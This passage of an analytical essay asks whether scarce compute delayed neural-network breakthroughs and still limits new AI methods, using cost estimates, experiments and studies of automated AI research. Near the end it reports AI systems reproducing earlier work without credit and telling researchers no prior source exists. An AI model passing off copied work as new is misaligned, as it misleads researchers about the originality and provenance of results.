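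GPUs, the chips behind the 2012 result, have improved more slowly. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that the GPUs typically used in machine-learning research doubled their performance per dollar every 2.07 years, or tenfold in about seven years. More recently, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew about 49% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, or tenfold in about six years. Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) found that the fall in the cost of computation had slowed only since the mid-2010s, too late to affect waits that ended in 2012 or 2015.

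### What could old computers train?

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* counts the compute in a training run by multiplying the number of multiply-and-add steps in one forward pass by two, because each step is two operations, and then by three, to include the backward pass. It multiplies the result by the number of examples the network processes during training, counting repeats.

Hinton's first test of backpropagation, the 8-3-8 encoder, had 59 adjustable numbers, made up of 48 connection weights and 11 constants, one for each hidden and output unit. Training it for 3,500 passes through the eight patterns would take 59 × 6 × 8 × 3,500, or about 10 million, FLOP. The number of passes is an assumption, but Rumelhart's group needed 2,825 for a task of similar size.

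The next table compares this with larger networks, using assumed speeds of 100,000 FLOP per second for the IBM 7094, a large computer of 1962, and 1 million for the CDC 6600, the fastest computer of 1964. The figures for NETtalk, LeNet-5 and the ImageNet winner come from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of the compute used to train AI systems.

| Network | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on an IBM 7094 | Time on a CDC 6600 |
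|---|---|---|---|
| 8-3-8 encoder | 10⁷ | 2 minutes | 10 seconds |
| NETtalk (1987) | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | 3 days | 8 hours |
| LeCun's zip code network (1989) | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 7 days | 18 hours |
| LeNet-5 (1998) | 2.8 × 10¹² | 11 months | 1 month |
| ImageNet winner (2012) | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 150,000 years | 15,000 years |

Epoch AI's estimate for the zip code network is much higher, at 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP. The lower figure comes from counting operations, multiplying 64,000 multiply-and-add steps by six and then by 167,693 presentations of a digit. The lower figure is more plausible, because the higher one would have required the original workstation to sustain almost 6 million FLOP per second for three days.

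A 1960s computer could therefore have done the arithmetic needed to train the networks that made backpropagation famous. Memory was a tighter limit. The 7094 held 32,768 numbers, enough for NETtalk's 18,629 weights but not for each weight's previous change as well, which was needed to follow the 1986 instructions. Training would have cost less than one might expect. A 7094 sold for about $3 million, or roughly $1,700 a day over five years of use. At that rate, training the encoder would have cost about two dollars and training NETtalk between $5,000 and $6,000, not counting staff and electricity.

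Researchers at the time used this much compute on learning machines. Epoch AI estimates 4.3 × 10⁸ FLOP for Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program and 7.2 × 10⁸ for a 1960 perceptron (Rosenblatt's type of learning machine). Its estimate for the 1986 *Nature* paper, presumably for the family-tree network, is 6.7 × 10⁸. No system listed between 1960 and 1986 has a higher estimate than the perceptron, although many have no estimate. OpenAI aimed for its figures for this period to be accurate only to within a factor of ten, and Epoch AI's may be no more exact.

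Compute per dollar grew roughly 100,000-fold over those 26 years. If a shortage of compute had limited experiments on learning, the experiments would probably have grown as computers became cheaper. Instead, they stayed about the same size and cost far less. A year after the *Nature* paper, NETtalk used about 40 times as much compute.

The programmer Damien Boureille (dbrll) recently tested old hardware by training a network with 1,216 weights on a PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer (*ATTN/11*, 2026). The network learned to reverse a sequence of eight digits in 5.5 minutes, and the whole program fitted in 32 kilobytes of memory. Dave Plummer, a retired developer, repeated the run on a PDP-11/44 in about 3.5 minutes, according to Tom's Hardware (*Veteran Windows dev shows off AI running on 47-year-old PDP11*).

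Boureille's first version, written in Fortran, would have taken about 6.5 hours to train the network. Giving each layer its own hand-tuned learning rate cut the estimate to 2.5 hours. Rewriting the program in assembly language, with simpler arithmetic, brought the time down to 5.5 minutes. Together, these changes made training about 70 times faster on the same hardware. But Boureille first worked out the arithmetic on a modern computer, and the network was a small transformer, a design published in 2017. Someone in the 1970s would have had to find both the design and the settings on the slow machine.

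A shortage of compute is therefore a poor explanation for why backpropagation was not demonstrated before 1986, although rationing of computer time may have played a part. There was no such wait for convolutional networks, because Fukushima reported a working one when he first described the method.

Gated recurrence is the exception. Epoch AI estimates 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOP for the 1997 LSTM paper, about 500 times the figure for the zip code network. At the speed LeCun's workstation achieved in 1989, that much computation would have taken four years. Workstations were faster by 1991, and the estimate probably covers one of the paper's longest tests, so Hochreiter could have tried his full memory module on an easier task. Still, his complaint about week-long runs is credible, and scarce compute may well explain part of the six years between his thesis and the journal paper.

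### When did the 2012 winner become affordable?

Krizhevsky's ImageNet network trained for five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. OpenAI estimated the compute in two ways, and both gave about 5 × 10¹⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP). The first estimate multiplied 1.2 million images by 90 passes through the dataset and 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, then by two because each step is two operations, and by three to cover both the forward and backward passes. The second multiplied the cards' rated speed by the training time and assumed that the program achieved a third of that speed.

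Hardware running at a third of its rated speed would need a rating of about 2,300 gigaflops (billion FLOP per second) to finish such a run in a week. HumanProgress' *Vastly Cheaper Computation* gives the price of one gigaflops as $18.7 million in 1984, $640 in 2000 and $0.03 in 2017. The hardware would therefore have cost about $44 billion in 1984, $1.5 million in 2000 and $70 in 2017. In 2012 the hardware cost about $1,000, since the two cards sold for roughly $500 each.

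If the price fell at a steady rate between 2000 and 2012, it reached $1 million in about 2001, $100,000 in 2004 and $10,000 in 2008. A company might have paid $1 million for an important result, while $10,000 is closer to what a university group could spend on work that might fail. The table compares the years when the price reached these two budgets with possible invention dates for the methods Krizhevsky's network used.

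| Date taken as the invention | Lag to 2012 (years) | Part before 2001 ($1 million budget) | Part before 2008 ($10,000 budget) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970, Linnainmaa's thesis | 42 | 31 years (74%) | 38 years (90%) |
| 1979, neocognitron | 33 | 22 years (67%) | 29 years (88%) |
| 1989, zip code network | 23 | 12 years (52%) | 19 years (83%) |
| 1998, LeNet-5 | 14 | 3 years (21%) | 10 years (71%) |

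A lack of compute can account for between a fifth and nine tenths of the wait, depending on the row and the budget. The number of years it cannot account for is the same in every row, 11 for the company and 4 for the university group, because moving the invention date only adds or removes years when the run was too expensive for that budget. To find out what else delayed the payoff, one should therefore look at the years from about 2001 to 2012.

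The estimated dates when training became affordable are probably too early. They cover a single run, but a researcher who needs ten runs to find good settings must spend ten times as much or wait ten times as long. The price for 2000 also seems to come from a cluster of ordinary PCs. Training one network on a cluster was hard because the computers had to exchange results constantly over slow connections.

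There is better evidence that large companies had enough compute by 2007. In June of that year Google published two language models. According to Epoch AI, training them took an estimated 7.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on 400 machines and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on 1,500 machines. Both figures exceed the estimate for the ImageNet winner. The models counted how often short sequences of words occur, a task that is easy to divide among many machines, so Google could not simply have trained a large neural network instead. But the figures show that a company would pay for that much computation when it expected a useful result.

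### Better methods or more compute?

For handwritten digits, two experiments come close to showing how well an old method would have worked with more compute, or a newer method with less. Price trends cannot show this.

In 2022, Karpathy reran LeCun's small zip code network and varied how it was trained. His copy of the original run took about 90 seconds on a laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster than the three days the original took on a Sun workstation. Karpathy could not find the original digits, so he shrank MNIST images to the same size, and he guessed some details missing from the 1989 paper. His copy had an error rate of 4.1%, compared with 5.0% for the original.

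He then added later techniques one by one:

- A modern way of measuring the error made the network fit its training examples perfectly, but raised the test error slightly, to 4.4%.
- A newer version of gradient descent, which adapts the step size for each weight, lowered it to 3.6%.
- Shifting the training images by up to a pixel, so that the network saw more variety, lowered it to 2.2%.
- Switching off random units during training (dropout), together with a simpler activation function, lowered it to 1.6%.

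Karpathy's final version needed almost four times as much training, which would have taken nearly 12 days in 1989. LeCun's group could have trained for that long, so it lacked the techniques rather than the compute to run them. But people had found these techniques through many experiments on faster machines. Karpathy also doesn't report using a separate set of digits to choose among changes, so some of the gain may come from picking changes that happened to suit the test digits.

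More data also helped. With the 1989 methods and 50,000 training digits instead of 7,291, the error fell to 2.7%, and with both the extra data and the later techniques it fell to 1.25%. But the run with more data alone made 100 passes through the larger set, processing about 30 times as many digits in total as the original run. This would have taken about three months on the 1989 workstation, so more labelled examples would have been of limited use to LeCun's group without a faster computer. Karpathy expected further large gains to require a bigger network, and so more compute.

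In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues did nearly the opposite, combining an old method with much more compute. They trained ordinary fully connected networks, without convolution, on MNIST using standard backpropagation and a single graphics card. The networks had two to nine hidden layers and between 1.3 million and 12.1 million weights. They slightly distorted all the training images at the start of every pass, so the same image hardly ever appeared twice.

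The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous records were 0.39% and 0.40%, both from more complicated methods. That is a margin of only four or five digits, which is weak evidence of a better method. A more informative comparison is with a plain network from 2003, which had a single hidden layer of 800 units and an error rate of 0.70%, twice as high.

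Training the best network took 114.5 hours on a graphics card. The card ran the forward and backward passes 40 times as fast as the group's ordinary processor, so training on that processor would have taken about six months. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that processors were at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried such networks on MNIST, more than a decade earlier. Training would have taken about ten years at that time.

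This is the clearest evidence that scarce compute delayed a good result. The labelled digits had been available since 1998, and the learning rule since 1986. Many researchers believed that the shrinking error signal kept plain networks with many layers from learning well, but Cireşan and colleagues found that such networks just needed more training time. They also used a method of distorting images that dates from 2003, so the experiment doesn't show that the 1986 learning rule alone would have been enough. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues later reduced the error rate to 0.31% by combining several networks (*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, 2011).

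### Data, software and interest

Digits are an easy case for the compute explanation because the data already existed. For photographs, there was no labelled set comparable in size and variety to ImageNet, which dates from 2009, when companies could first afford the hardware. University groups got the data and the compute within about a year of each other, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more. Both were probably necessary. A network the size of Krizhevsky's would have badly overfitted a small collection, learning its particular images instead of what they had in common.

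Software accounts for part of the remaining delay. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, point out that researchers had used GPUs for machine learning since 2005 and had trained convolutional networks on them by 2006. But programmers had to write their calculations as drawing operations until 2007, when Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its cards in a language similar to C. Schmidhuber reports that the 2006 convolutional network ran 4 times as fast on a GPU as on an ordinary processor, while his own group's 2011 version ran 60 times as fast. Both the chips and people's ability to use them had improved in the meantime.

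It is less clear how much the newer training techniques mattered. Krizhevsky's network used dropout and a simpler activation function, which Schmidhuber argues were helpful but not required. His group's GPU-trained network won four image contests in 2011 and 2012 without them. In one, on recognizing traffic signs, its error rate was 0.56%, half that of people. In his view, the only really important task left was speeding up known methods with GPUs. He has an interest in this conclusion, because it makes his group's 2011 network the breakthrough and Krizhevsky's a successor. The contests were also smaller than ImageNet, where dropout helped more because the network was so large. Still, the four wins are good evidence that training the older design quickly was enough to get important results.

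Lack of interest is the hardest explanation to separate from lack of compute, because people who do not expect a method to work will not pay for large experiments. Sevilla and colleagues estimated the training compute of over 100 notable systems and found that it doubled every 21 months between 1952 and 2010. Compute per dollar grew slightly faster than that over most of the period, so researchers were apparently not increasing their spending per run. From 2010, training compute doubled about every six months, far faster than prices fell, so researchers were spending more and using more chips at once.

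The early trend rests on only 19 systems, so the comparison is rough. But if expense were the only obstacle to large runs before 2010, at least a few rich sponsors would probably have paid for one ahead of the trend, as governments did for weather forecasting and nuclear weapons research. OpenAI attributes the slow early growth to both limited machines and limited willingness to spend. It also found that periods of enthusiasm and disappointment about AI had little effect on the compute used. Spending per run seems to have risen only after people saw that larger networks trained on GPUs gave better results, and they could not see that until such runs were cheap enough to try without much justification. So expensive compute can cause a lack of interest as well as result from it.

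### Which payoffs had to wait for compute?

The case for compute is strongest for the 2012 ImageNet result. Nobody had enough compute to produce it until about 2000, and a university group couldn't have afforded enough until several years later. The result came within about four years of that point, and the arrival of usable GPU software from 2007 and of ImageNet in 2009 can account for most of those four years. But compute alone does not explain the full 33-year wait, since people working on images also lacked backpropagation until the late 1980s and enough labelled photographs until 2009.

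Cheque reading is a weaker case for a shortage of compute. Epoch AI estimates that LeNet-5, a close relative of the network the banks used, took about 170,000 times less compute to train than the ImageNet winner. At the 1984 price, hardware that could train it in a week would have cost about $260,000, and by the end of the decade perhaps a tenth of that. A company like AT&T could therefore afford the compute by the time LeCun had his first convolutional network working in 1989. The seven years until banks used such a network were probably spent mostly on collecting data, getting the system to read whole amounts instead of single digits, and building a product that banks would trust.

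For gated recurrence, a shortage of compute could explain the wait at universities but not at Google. The estimates leave out the LSTMs in speech products but include a translation system that Google built from LSTMs in 2014, which trained for ten days on eight GPUs. OpenAI estimates that it used about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, 17 times as much as the ImageNet winner, and Epoch AI's estimate is seven times as high as OpenAI's. In 2005, when the standard version of the LSTM appeared, a dollar bought about a sixtieth as much compute as in 2014. Hardware for the same run would have cost as much as about 500 of those GPUs, which no university group could have afforded for one experiment. Google could have, since by 2007 it was using 1,500 machines to count words.

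## Is compute still what holds new AI methods back?

Researchers can study this question more directly for recent methods than for backpropagation, because papers on language models usually describe their training runs in detail. Three studies from 2025 suggest that many new methods take little compute to develop by current standards, but that the most valuable ones give their full benefit only in very large training runs.

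All three studies cover pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Two compare methods by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If the old method needs 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the new one needs 2 × 10¹⁸, the gain is 3. The third adds up the compute researchers used to develop each method.

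### Gains that grow with scale

Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which algorithms were responsible. They started with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million weights and swapped its components for older ones, one at a time. Most components improved efficiency by a factor of less than 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four components gave a factor of 3.55, but the measured combined gain was 1.33.

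They then trained transformers and LSTMs in a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights, and fitted a curve to each family:

loss − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−α)

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the text, 1.9 is the part of it that no model can remove, and *C* is the training compute. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformers and 0.067 for the LSTMs. To match an LSTM trained with compute *C*, a transformer therefore needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.067/0.093), or *C*^0.72. Its advantage grows as *C*^0.28, nearly doubling with each tenfold increase in compute. By these curves, the advantage is about 7-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP and about 340-fold at 10²² FLOP.

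The other change whose benefit grew with scale was a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. Under the earlier rule, published by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2020, a developer with 100 times more compute would make the model about 29 times larger and use about 3.5 times more text. Under the newer "Chinchilla" rule, which DeepMind published in 2022, the developer would increase both about tenfold. The two rules give similar results in small training runs but differ more in larger ones.

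Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the compute used for leading models in 2023, replacing LSTMs with transformers gave a 352-fold gain, the new rule a 3.7-fold gain, and everything else they counted a 2.6-fold gain. Because these gains multiply, giving a total of 3,360-fold, the team compares them on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the two changes that depend on scale, transformers and the new rule, account for 88% of the total.

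The total is much less certain than the ranking. The estimate for 2023 assumes that the curves hold for runs tens of thousands of times larger than any in the experiment. When the group varied the gap between the two exponents by 25%, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two changes still accounted for most of the total.

The 88% estimate may be too low because it assumes that mixture-of-experts, a way of using only part of a model for each word, gives a twofold gain at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies in which this gain grew with compute. One estimated a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other a twentyfold gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP.

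These results measure how much a method helps, not how much compute it takes to find. Transformers already beat LSTMs severalfold in the smallest experiments, so researchers did not need 2023 levels of compute to notice the advantage.

### What new methods cost to develop

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, directly estimated how much compute it took to develop new methods. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each innovation, he added up the compute used in all the experiments reported in the original paper. He also estimated the speed of the hardware used.

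The compute needed to develop each of the 36 innovations ranges from almost nothing to nearly 4 × 10²³ FLOP. The experiments in the 2017 transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while those behind the Chinchilla rule took about 10²³, or 2,600 times as much. Researchers could find the rule only by training many models of different sizes to see how best to divide compute between model size and training data. Nine of the innovations needed a negligible amount of compute. Most of these nine spread the same calculation over many chips, so their inventors needed a lot of hardware, but only for short tests.

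Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under strict compute limits. About half would have been possible if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The same was true with a limit of eight H100s per project, the Nvidia chips that many AI companies were using by 2023. He concluded that such limits alone would probably not slow progress dramatically.

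The inventors used more compute than these estimates show, because published papers leave out most failed experiments. But they might have managed with less if compute had been scarce. Leaving out the negligible cases, compute per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, while compute per dollar grew only 1.3-fold. Between 1960 and 1986, by contrast, experiments on learning machines stayed about the same size as computers became far cheaper. The recent growth does not prove that new ideas now require more compute, since researchers with large clusters may simply run larger experiments.

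Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted seven advances by whether their benefits depend on scale. They classed the transformer, mixture-of-experts and two more efficient forms of attention as compute-dependent. They classed the other three as compute-independent: layer normalization, which keeps the network's internal signals in a suitable range; rotary embeddings, which encode the order of words; and FlashAttention, which runs attention faster on a GPU.

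They tested five of the seven, leaving out the transformer itself and mixture-of-experts, on models with about 50 million and 110 million weights:

| Method | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Those three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
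| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

A gain below 1 means that the method wasted compute. Sanderson and colleagues take the improvement in the last two rows as a sign that these methods need scale. But the gains from the supposedly independent methods shrank just as clearly, and the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The results for the larger model are also inconsistent, because sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542), which should have given it a gain above 1. The experiment tested only two model sizes, both small, so it is weak evidence for the classification. The gains that Sanderson and colleagues estimated from published results are better evidence. These were 20 to 50 for the transformer but only about 1.7 for layer normalization and rotary embeddings.

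### Charging one idea to three papers

None of the three studies traces ideas to their first appearance. Gundlach and colleagues measure progress from a generic LSTM that was available by 2012, so their estimate leaves out the earlier work of Hochreiter, Schmidhuber and Gers. The choice of starting point also changes the apparent speed of progress. For the same series of mixture-of-experts transformers, they found progress of about 63% a year when measured from the LSTM and none when measured from an ordinary transformer. Barnett attributes each innovation to the paper that the model's developers cited. Developers tend to cite their own colleagues, and DeepSeek had developed 5 of the 17 innovations he listed for DeepSeek-V3. Sanderson and colleagues classify an advance by where its largest benefits appear, regardless of where it began.

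Mixture-of-experts shows how the choice of origin paper matters for estimates of compute. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a gate that decides how much to rely on each one. In current language models the gate selects only a few experts for each word, so a model can have very many weights without using them all at once. Barnett treats DeepSeekMoE, a January 2024 paper, as the source of the idea and puts the compute at 1.19 × 10²³ FLOP. Sanderson and colleagues trace the idea from a 1991 paper by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton through a 2017 paper by Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google, but do not estimate the compute for either.

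In their 1991 paper, Jacobs and colleagues trained a system to distinguish four vowels from two measured frequencies. Their largest version had eight experts without hidden units and needed about 1,100 passes through 200 examples. If each expert had one output per vowel, the system had about 120 weights. At about 6 FLOP per weight per example, one training run took 120 × 6 × 200 × 1,100, or about 1.6 × 10⁸ FLOP. They ran this version, a smaller one and two ordinary networks 25 times each, for an estimated total of roughly 10¹⁰ FLOP. The fastest computer of 1964 could have done that in a few hours.

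The transformer paper, by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, compared its model's training compute with that of earlier translation systems. It put Shazeer's two main 2017 systems at 2.0 × 10¹⁹ and 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Shazeer's group also ran other experiments, so the sum of these figures is a minimum for the group's total compute.

| Paper charged with the idea | Compute (FLOP) | Possible under the GPT-2 limit? | Years until DeepSeek-V3 (2024) |
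|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues (1991) | About 10¹⁰ | Yes | 33 |
| Shazeer and colleagues (2017) | At least 1.4 × 10²⁰ | Yes | 7 |
| DeepSeekMoE (2024) | 1.19 × 10²³ | No | 0 |

The compute attributed to inventing mixture-of-experts differs by a factor of about ten trillion depending on which paper is credited. Dating the method to 1991 has the same problem as dating ResNet to Hochreiter's thesis, because the early version lacked something that later users needed. It trained all its experts on every example, so it did not save compute, and saving compute is the main reason for using the method today. Shazeer's version did save compute, so it is the best choice for the first mixture-of-experts in the current sense. DeepSeekMoE refined it by using more, smaller experts. If the method is dated to Shazeer's version, it moves from the innovations that the GPT-2 limit would have prevented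 to those it would have allowed.

Changing one entry hardly affects the overall result. GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, and 21 of the 36 innovations used that much or less. Moving mixture-of-experts into that group would make it 22. But the compute figures for other ideas on the list also depend on which paper is chosen. A 2021 method for computing attention without storing the full table of comparisons between words took about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Six months later, FlashAttention, which does this in a way better suited to GPUs, took over 300 times as much. Earlier papers sometimes use more compute than later ones. Meta's original work on training models to predict several words at once used more than twice as much as DeepSeek's later version.

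Crediting ideas to earlier papers generally strengthens the case that limiting compute would not stop new ideas from appearing, but it does not show that anyone could have made good use of them. No one could have known from the vowel experiment alone that the method would help a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

### Can research labour replace experiments?

Whether compute still holds back new methods matters in practice because AI systems now do part of the work of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic according to which AI did 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with people supervising only in broad outline, up from 1% in March. Adding millions of automated researchers will not speed up progress much without more chips if compute is the main constraint,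 but it could help a great deal if new methods depend on someone working out a recipe or noticing a forgotten paper.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute *K* and research labour *L* into a single quantity of research effort:

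*F* = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ sets the weight of compute. Suppose compute and labour have equal weight, and labour grows 100-fold while compute stays the same. With σ = 2.58, research effort rises about 35-fold. With σ = 0.5, it at most doubles, however much labour grows. With σ close to 0, it does not rise at all, because every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute.

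Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies used far more of it per employee, which gave σ = 2.58. But experiments may have to grow as the largest models do. When they measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, the estimate was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. The same data therefore imply that labour can easily replace compute or can't replace it at all, depending on how compute is measured.

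The data can't show which version is right. There were only 27 observations, one per company per year. The researchers also had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this assumption nearly fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance and makes the second estimate especially unreliable.

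Labour may be able to substitute for compute, because better researchers waste fewer experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that labour can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than estimates from other industries suggest. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected abundant AI labour to help by designing better experiments, catching subtle bugs and stopping unpromising runs early. They guessed that progress might become 2 to 20 times faster, but were very unsure.

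*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides some direct evidence on this question. It tested AI models and 24 human experts on eight AI research problems, with at least two experts on each. Each model or expert only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less compute than the best human attempts to reach the same results (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

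More reasoning also seemed to save compute. A slightly older model became about 1.4 times as efficient when the group made it keep reasoning while its experiments ran, although the interval for that figure includes the possibility of no improvement. But the problems were small and gave quick, clear feedback. When the group hid the scoring method on four of them, the two models it tested became roughly half as efficient.

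Other evidence suggests that poor experiments can limit research more than a shortage of chips. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), AI agents that wrote whole research papers did no better with eight H100s than with less powerful A6000 cards. Their average score from an automated reviewer was 4.51 with the A6000s and 4.26 with the H100s. More compute didn't help because the agents designed their experiments badly. This limit on the quality of labour may disappear as models improve.

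Compute may still limit new methods because someone has to test which ideas work. Two people interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that AI can easily produce many ideas, but that telling the good ones from the bad is harder. If that takes large experiments, more ideas would only add to the number waiting to be tested. The results of Gundlach and colleagues strengthen this concern, because a method whose benefit grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small test.

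These results may not hold in the future, however. Using figures from an earlier version of the paper, Forethought estimates that holding training runs at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have lengthened the time for algorithms to double in efficiency from about 7 months to 13. This suggests that progress would slow if the supply of chips stopped growing. But larger runs may also make new kinds of improvement possible, and it is hard to predict from past progress how many there are.

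Another problem is duplication, which Trammell (2026) raises in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Two factories can make twice as many goods as one by doing the same thing, but when two research teams make the same discovery, the second adds almost nothing. Backpropagation was reinvented repeatedly, and most of its later inventors would have contributed more if they had known about the earlier work and started from there. Unless they shared their results, a million copies of one AI model might duplicate each other's work even more often, since they would tend to have the same ideas.

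Chan and colleagues, including Hinton, Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence on compute mixed. They consider a self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress possible, partly because of estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is above 1, each improvement in AI adds enough research labour to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but these figures imply acceleration only if nothing else becomes a bottleneck. The group accepts that better software alone could not produce this acceleration if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, but nobody knows how far this will work for new methods.

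The older methods include examples of both situations. In 1982, an AI assistant could have written the backpropagation program that took Hinton a weekend, and the program would have run on the computers of the time. But no number of assistants could have trained the 2012 ImageNet winner on those computers.

### Forgotten work and uncredited copying

More research labour should help most with finding forgotten methods, because that takes far less compute than testing new ones. A language model can search by meaning instead of keyword, and in many languages. In principle, a neural network researcher in 1980 could have used one to find the calculation they needed in a Finnish thesis on rounding errors, if someone had digitised the thesis.

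There is some evidence that AI can recover neglected work in mathematics. In October 2025, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-5 to look for published solutions to problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It found solutions to ten that were listed as open on a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. An OpenAI executive first announced that GPT-5 had solved these problems, then withdrew the statement after Bloom explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. The episode also shows how easily people can mistake a recovered result for a new one.

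AI systems can also repeat earlier work without crediting it. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts in language processing to examine 50 research proposals and papers written by AI. Unlike reviewers in earlier studies, these experts were told to assume plagiarism and look for the source. They judged a document plagiarised if its method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, or if it took a large part of its method from two or three papers without credit. The researchers who wrote the source papers confirmed the plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. Counting cases where those researchers could not be reached, the share was 36%.

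The experts did not examine any human-written proposals in the same way, so the result does not show that AI copies more than people do. Most of the documents also came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that is now far behind the best. Even so, the automatic checks missed the plagiarised proposals. The system that produced the new proposals searched a large database of papers for similar work and discarded any close matches, but this removed only about 1% of proposals. If such a search misses a recent paper in the same field, it is even less likely to find an old one written for a different purpose and in different terms.

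In a more recent test of originality, Jaffe and Sherburn had another model search the literature and classify 540 of the AI submissions from their experiment. None contained a structural component new to the literature, and most of the better ones combined published methods. The human experts did not invent anything by this standard either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned them and 8% modified them, so the result may reflect the tasks more than a limit of AI. A lack of compute alone is not an obvious explanation, since an H100 running at a third of its rated speed for 40 hours performs about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, slightly more than all the experiments in the transformer paper used.

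Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, describes how a researcher can unintentionally copy work without credit. The researcher asks a model for a proof, and the model reproduces one from its training data in different words. The researcher then asks whether the result is known, is told that no earlier source could be found, and publishes it as new. Mossel does not measure how often this happens, and his claim that much of the recent literature contains such plagiarism goes beyond his evidence. But AI could plausibly increase the number of false rediscoveries in this way.

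Under the rule Schmidhuber applies to people, the researcher would have done nothing wrong until someone pointed out the earlier work. An uncredited copy can still make a forgotten method available, so it could shorten the wait before the method proves useful while making the history harder to reconstruct. To tell a rediscovery from a copy, historians would need to know what was in the model's training data and what the researcher asked it. Mossel proposes that anyone who credits a discovery to AI should publish both. Apart from IBM's Granite models, which he names as an exception, no major commercial model has public training data.
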